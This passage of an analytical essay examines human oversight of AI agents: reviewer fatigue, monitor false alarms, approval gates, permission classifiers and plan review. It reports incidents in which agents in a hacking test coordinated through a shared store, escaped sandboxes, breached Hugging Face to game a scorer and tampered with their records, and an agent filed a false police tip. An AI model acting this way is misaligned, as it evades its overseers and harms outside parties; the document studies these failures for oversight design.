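The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" also combines two effects. People lose skill when they stop doing the work, and they lose concentration when they check for too long, as happens with repeated requests for permission. Checking can itself be practice, since an editor who corrects other people's prose doesn't usually forget how to write. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the task without AI to preserve skill, and take breaks and rotate between jobs to preserve concentration. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output. This would help with misplaced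 confidence, because a reviewer who learns that she caught four of ten planted errors has a better measure of her checking than how sure she feels.

### Showing the parts that matter

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that current displays are badly designed and that better ones would let people follow an agent without reading everything, but they argue that explanations still depend on the reader's judgement and can make people trust a system too much. Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that a display should highlight the cues that let a user recognise a failure in time to act. The right cues depend on the task and the reader. An expert doing high-stakes work may need the detailed trace, while a beginner may do better with an alert and a simple summary.

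Ryo used this kind of cue to check an agent's analysis of how flies walk. For each frame of video, the agent had to decide whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo's first check was a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If both rise together, he can tell at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

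A second plot showed the speed of a leg, smoothed to remove jitter, with a dotted line at 20 millimetres a second. The leg counted as planted below the line and swinging above it. Ryo could see the rule and the data in one picture, though a trained classifier might have sorted the frames as well or better. Shaded bands marked when the fly was walking, because the labels mean nothing while it is standing still or grooming. The data for the bands came from a separate file, and the analysis had to match its frames with those of the leg data.

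An agent can make a mistake here that doesn't show in the plot. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, also common in laboratories, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data from one to the other without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame and is attached to the wrong moment in the fly's walk. The program still runs without an error message, the two lines still alternate, and the shaded bands look about right.

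The plots are one scientist's practice, and Passi and Singh did not test whether they help other people catch errors. The evaluation of the redesigned Magentic-UI display is closer to such a test, and people were faster with the new display but did not catch more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a system could point out which requirements no test has covered. In the billing task, a note that nobody had tested refunds would have directed reviewers to the defect. Software could produce that note by comparing the tests with the requirements, because the requirements were written down.

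No requirement mentioned how two programming languages number their frames. A short test video would be a good cue for that error if Ryo already knew that a leg first leaves the ground at frame 100. If the agent's output gave 101, he could spot the error by comparing the two numbers, without reading a trace. But someone has to suspect this kind of error before they can prepare the video.

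## Whether oversight can keep pace with speed and volume

Premise 4 of the argument from transparency to control requires a principal to understand the record in time to act, so being able to recognise an error is not enough. An agent can make this impossible by working too fast or by producing more than anyone can read. But in several incidents in 2026, the people in charge had days or weeks to act, and either didn't look at the record or looked and let the agents continue.

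### The timing condition

To prevent a harm, someone has to detect that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and stop the agent. This works only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm),

where *t*(harm) is the time between the agent's action and the moment when nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost.

The time available to correct a mistake depends on the action. Suppose the mail service in the inbox example keeps deleted messages for 30 days. A parent who notices after a week that the school bulletin is gone can restore it in a minute, but one who notices after five weeks can't. The agent's speed makes no difference here. If the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, *t*(harm) is close to zero, so even a perfect live display comes too late and only a check before the action could help.

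Some harms grow by the minute. In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry where programmers get Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, according to Android Authority. If it spread at a steady rate, a person who removed it after half an hour would have prevented only about half of the damage.

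### The volume condition

People must also be able to read as fast as the agents act. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 3,000 actions in total. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing each hour's actions takes 25 person-hours, so the company would need 25 people reading without a break, one for every two agents. Review would likely take longer than 30 seconds for any action that makes sense only in light of earlier ones.

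The obvious way to reduce the work is to read only a sample. One per cent of the actions is 30 an hour, which one person can read in 15 minutes. The chance that the sample includes a harmful action depends on how many harmful actions there are.

| Harmful actions | Chance that a random 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling is a good way to learn about common faults, such as agents regularly exaggerating their success, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous payment. Even when the sample includes that payment, the reviewer usually sees it after the money has gone.

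### Automated monitors and false alarms

The main answer to both problems is to have software review the agents' actions. A monitor, whether it applies fixed rules or is a language model, can check every action without the lapses in attention that affect human reviewers. But it makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, most of its alerts will be false.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

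- Harmful actions caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 1 in 106

This is still a great improvement, because people read only 1 per cent of the actions to find 95 per cent of the harm. The company with 50 agents produces a million actions in about two weeks, so its monitor would raise about 30 alerts an hour. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs two or three reviewers at all times.

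If only one person reviews the alerts, the backlog grows by 18 an hour. After eight hours, 144 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 hours for review. The volume of alerts has made the response too slow, even though the monitor works instantly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of concern.

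An overloaded reviewer may also start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly, because after a hundred false alarms in a row it is reasonable to expect another. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. The faulty tasks then stayed in training longer than they should have.

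The company could make its monitor less sensitive. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and the monitor would probably miss more harm. Or the company could pass the alerts to a second monitor. If that one keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, the reviewers get about 86 real alerts and 500 false ones, so roughly one alert in seven is real. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes, but monitors built on the same model may overlook the same things.

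### What the principal controls when software does the reading

A principal who relies on a monitor no longer judges most of what her agents do. Instead, she decides what the monitor checks for, what level of confidence triggers an alert, and what happens next. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority over every action, while the monitor gains real authority over which ones she considers. This can be sound, but she has to know how well the monitor works.

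A person who investigates a monitor's alerts learns how many were false, but not how many harmful actions the monitor missed. She can estimate how many it misses by planting harmful actions. If she plants 100 and the monitor catches 95, it probably catches between 89 and 98 per cent of all actions of that kind. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of harm that she didn't think of planting.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. OpenAI's monitor flagged 13.62 per cent of Astra's test turns for lower-severity misconduct. At that rate, 20 million turns would produce 2.7 million flags. No company could have people read them all, so somebody has to decide which kinds of misconduct no person will review.

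### Monitoring in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' reasoning and tool calls. It covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. OpenAI sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate properly. The monitor flagged at most about one run in 20,000, so a real monitor can raise far fewer alerts than the one in the calculation above.

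The low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but this is an easy test, because employees can report only what they notice. The checks also took place after the agent had acted, so they could limit a harm that develops over hours but not prevent a leak.

The monitor covered coding, but OpenAI gave less attention to its research tests. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored its internal coding agents, but it watched only some high-risk tests in real time. For most tests, it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those that other organisations ran for it. Both companies thus had the least oversight when they tested what models could do without the usual safeguards.

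### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes that kept them off the internet and apart from one another. But they could all reach Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages, and by May some agents in training were using it to leave notes for others.

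OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how much its staff could see.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
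| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under the agents' activity. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet, started a new message board and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert | Nothing |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
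| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents might be responsible |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files during the five days from 8 to 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

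The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A human team that noticed the intrusion in the morning might have lost control of the systems by the evening. But when the attack started, two weeks after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's responders already knew that the agents were using a message board. That information did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who OpenAI says were unaware of the board and its importance even after the outage of 5 July.

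Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, even though it could see only the effects on its own servers. OpenAI had a better record in the agents' reasoning and tool calls, but it wasn't reading that record during those days.

Volume doesn't fully explain this. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, but reading one would have been enough to discover the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of their runs used the board. A random 1 per cent sample of all the runs would have had about a 1 in 170,000 chance of missing every one of those. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and the sample would already have had a 40 per cent chance of including one of them. Many runs were millions of tokens long, so a person could not have read even the sample quickly, but a monitor could have searched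 it.

OpenAI could also have chosen better which runs to review. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If misconduct followed the same pattern, a reviewer who sampled only runs on unsolved tasks would have found about four times as much misconduct for the same effort as one who sampled from all runs. The ExploitGym paper had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

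### An alert more than a day before the breach

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had been on the new message board for about 60 hours before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and they wrote openly about cheating. A model that reveals less in its reasoning, such as Astra, would be harder to catch this way.

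The statement is still a judgement made in hindsight. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so the monitor had an advantage that no monitor will have with the next surprise. A page is also only an alert, and in June the staff who received an alert let the test continue. Even with a page, avoiding the breach would have required someone to make a different decision with similar information.

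OpenAI's new procedure addresses that decision. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

The events of 19 July give an idea of how much this would help. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after that alert, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own stores. A response on the new schedule would have paused the agents by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before that.

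On 11 July, the same 30-minute schedule would have been too slow to prevent some of the harm. Agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first server disclosed confidential data. By the time a notification arrived 30 minutes after the disclosure, hundreds of agents could already read the credentials. Hugging Face could still cancel them, but only an earlier alert could have prevented the leak. The 30 minutes also start when the monitor flags the activity, which may be long after the agent began it.

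The rule will be hard to follow if there are many false alarms. Each unresolved alert interrupts an experiment, so staff will have a reason to decide quickly that alerts are false. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. Anthropic has gone further for its own high-risk tests, with a classifier that blocks sandbox escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Meeting the timing condition then no longer depends on how fast a person reacts, but the classifier also ends some legitimate tasks by mistake.

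### Records that only software could read

People who investigate afterwards have more time, but they may have even more to read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. One million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which takes 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

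The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to follow and could only spot-check. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to these agents, although the agents made errors that went uncorrected for some time. Some agents involved in the incident had also tampered with parts of their own records.

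The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also think they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

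Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff discovered a fourth case, from January, while collecting material for METR.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending 30 seconds on each of these would need about 38 working years. The wider search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is reassuring about cases that resemble the known ones, but it depends on one Claude model's reading of what other Claude models did.

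### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic reported a further set of incidents, from its tests and its internal use of Claude. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
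- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says that their effects were minimal.

On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or send anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia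 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

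From the first day, Anthropic could have looked at the run, and the website had the tip itself, though nothing in the tip identified the sender as an AI agent. The spam filter prevented the harm without anyone understanding what had happened. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days on it long before Anthropic noticed, regardless of how fast the agent worked.

### Failures of speed, of looking and of acting

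Delay has different causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Episode | Time available or lost | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Two weeks before the breach | Staff looked but didn't stop the test |
| New message board from 8 July | About 60 hours before the breach | Nobody looked |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Under three hours before agents read stored secrets | Staff acted too slowly |
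| Claude's access to a real system in January | Anthropic found it in August | Nobody looked, and the first search missed it |
| False police tip | 81 days until the police knew | Nobody looked in time |

Speed was the main problem only in the response on 19 July, where faster monitors and automatic shutdown would help. The message board problem was a failure to look, which calls for wider coverage, and even a slow monitor would have helped. The alert worked on 27 June, so the remedy there is a rule about who decides and what happens when they are unsure.

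These categories overlap. Anthropic reviewed only a sample of most tests, and companies sample partly because they have more transcripts than anyone can read. A failure to look can therefore result from volume, when someone has accepted in advance that some transcripts will go unread. Automated monitors weaken this excuse by making it practical to examine nearly every transcript at least once.

Hindsight also makes the failures to act look simpler than they were. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so staff could easily have taken an alert about probing as a sign that the test was working. Judging the 27 June decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had correctly ignored in previous months, but OpenAI's report does not include that number.

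## Approval before an action

A monitor that raises an alert after an agent has acted can only limit the damage. An approval gate puts the check first, because the agent has to wait for permission before it acts. Suppose the agent that cleared an inbox of newsletters had to ask before deleting anything. The gate would work in five steps:

1. Propose: the model writes a tool call that would delete 590 messages.
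2. Pause: the scaffolding holds the call back.
3. Show: the user sees a prompt that describes the deletion.
4. Decide: she approves or refuses.
5. Resume: the scaffolding carries out the call, or tells the model that she refused and lets it continue from there.

The messages stay where they are until she answers, so the agent's speed no longer matters. She has the authority to refuse, and refusing stops the deletion. Approval seems to turn visibility into control because, for this one action, it gives her the time that premise 4 requires and makes premises 5 and 6 true. Her control still depends on what the prompt shows her and how carefully she reads it. A prompt that listed all 85 senders might lead her to keep the school bulletin, but "Delete 590 messages?" probably wouldn't.

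A user can also approve a whole plan. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a browser agent that drafts its steps, lets the user edit them, and runs nothing until she accepts the plan. This interrupts her only once, less often than approving actions individually, but she is approving a forecast of what the agent will do instead of a concrete action.

### Approval fatigue

In Manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

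A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. But people who use agents do report approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some users avoid the requests by granting standing permission for whole classes of commands.

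Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of that half, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't, and they remained more likely to do so even after allowing for how much they used agents.

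The prompts themselves are part of the problem. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the file, and even a user who reads the whole prompt learns almost nothing about what will happen.

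### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

Anthropic's alternative to Manual mode is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the permission classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on all other actions, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about any it flagged. As Anthropic described the design in March, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the tools' results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

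If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In August, Anthropic published an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

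The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that they blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

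The calculation assumes that people would review requests the same way if a classifier screened them first. They would see far fewer requests and might read them more carefully, or they might read them less carefully because software had already checked them.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

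Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. A developer whose own database is at risk may check more carefully. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

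People have done much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of them were for actions that should have been blocked. In Anthropic's study, one bad command came among many routine ones. The 13.6 per cent figure therefore describes people clicking through technical commands on a project that isn't theirs, rather than the general limit of human review.

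### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions.

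Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. The gate could look worse than it is if people choose Manual mode because their work is riskier, or better than it is if people who choose auto mode give their agents longer and more ambitious tasks.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode produces 24 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 380 sessions in total in Manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares will be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, although the two modes are equally safe. The difference in safety may well be real, but these percentages can't establish it without the underlying session counts.

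Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

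In another outside test, the company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the classifier contributed.

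The best figures for actions that an agent takes out of eagerness to help date from March, when Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The classifier missed 17 per cent of these cases, and it also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

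### How more requests can catch less

If attention runs out, it matters which requests use it up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the requests accumulate. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. The chance falls to 60 per cent by the 45th request and to 20 per cent by the 65th, where it stays.

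Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An AI model gave each one a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, these were the results for the safest policy and for reviewing everything:

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64% | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

Harmless requests use up attention that the reviewer could give to dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of the 125 actions are dangerous and they are spread evenly through the day. A reviewer who sees all 125 has an average reliability of about 48 per cent, and so catches about 10 of the 20. Now suppose software lets through, without review, 45 actions that it classifies as low-risk, including 2 dangerous ones by mistake. The reviewer sees only the other 80, with an average reliability of about 65 per cent,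 and catches about 12 of the remaining 18, which is more than before even though 2 dangerous actions were never reviewed.

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. If reviewers stayed equally alert all day, sending them everything would always catch the most. The best share to send also depends on how well the software ranks risks and on the reviewer's capacity, and it rose to 72 per cent for a capacity of 50. The set of actions was small and deliberately difficult. One person's labels served as the standard, and two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous.

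Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not that they start out perfect. Sending a reviewer fewer requests can protect her attention, but it can't help her catch a bad command she would have approved even when fresh.

Yan's experiment is a small test of this. In one version, a model let routine actions through and sent participants only 10 of the 18 requests, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven, no better than people who saw every request. Turan's model would also predict no gain, because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone with a capacity of 25.

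Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and although nobody had asked for the call, they may have been glad of it. Principals can use a gate to extend an agent's authority as well as to enforce its limits, so an approval rate doesn't show whether they were inattentive or had changed their minds.

### Approving a plan

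People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. A user who rejects a plan has compared it with what she wants, though she may just want a different design and not have spotted a danger.

Plan approval is useful where mistakes have serious consequences. *Osprey* (2025) describes a system for running particle accelerators in which the agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything in the accelerator changes. They can also see how the steps fit together, which they could not do if the agent requested approval for each step separately.

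People can tire of reviewing plans too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed through the review. One practitioner admitted to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five of the ten had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result later.

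Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which displays the agent's assumptions and decisions separately and lets the developer comment on each part of the plan. Sixteen developers each used Waypoint for one task and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. An agent then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
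| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' own additions that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

In the longer review, developers focused their requests more on what the software had to do and how to verify it, and less on how the plan looked. They also became more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unattended, although they scored no better on a quiz about the plan. The last row allows only a rough comparison, because part of the extra time went to the agent's own revisions and the two sets of additions were different.

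The last row also shows why accepting a plan is weaker than approving an action. In ordinary plan mode, agents failed to carry out seven of the 18 developer additions in the accepted plan. One agent wrote only the server side of a feature and left out the planned web and mobile versions, yet its work passed every test of the required behaviour. Even with Waypoint, an agent used a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out.

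A plan gate therefore needs a way to detect when the agent departs from the plan. The agent could list each promised step with evidence that it was done, as Waypoint's agent does, though the agent produces that list itself. Software outside the agent could also stop the agent when it attempts an action the plan doesn't cover.

### Lost control or good delegation

When a classifier approves an action, the principal hasn't seen the action and may never learn of it. On one view she has lost control, because the real authority over each action now belongs to software whose standards she didn't write. Many principals never chose this arrangement, because auto mode became the default. The same company trained both the agent and the classifier, so they may share blind spots.

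Defenders of the classifier can reply that the principal had little control to lose. A person who blocks only 14 of every 100 dangerous commands is deciding very little, even though each one needs her approval. Principals have long delegated checks to people who are better at them, such as auditors and security guards, without giving up control of their affairs. The principal can still set rules, see what the classifier blocked and take back the decisions that matter most to her.

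Both arguments depend on what the classifier has to judge. Software may well be better than a tired person at judging whether a command would destroy a database, since that is largely a technical question. But whether the principal wanted that particular database deleted depends on her intentions, which may not be written down anywhere.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of judgement by giving Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 routine technical tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the permission classifier approved. Across all tasks, the agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the three products' classifiers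 approved between 54 and 93 per cent.

In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests, such as a rule that the agent could delete only the user's own files, and showed the classifiers the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated |
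|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The classifiers also blocked fewer permitted actions once the rules were clear. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The percentages are based on few actions (24 for Claude Code), and the stated rules were complete, which a real user's rules would seldom be.

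Claude Code's classifier stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study but missed more than half of the bad actions in Yang and colleagues' study. The results differ because the commands in the first study were obviously dangerous, while the actions in the second were harmful because they crossed a limit that nobody had stated. A user who approves actions herself has an advantage in such cases, because she knows without being told that she doesn't want to delete a colleague's files. But she can use that knowledge only if the approval prompt shows whose files they are.

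The classifier may not apply a rule that the principal has stated. In one run, Codex's classifier rated 30 of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In most of these cases, its rationale was that the effects would be small or reversible. The principal loses control when the classifier approves an action the principal has ruled out, even if the action does no damage.

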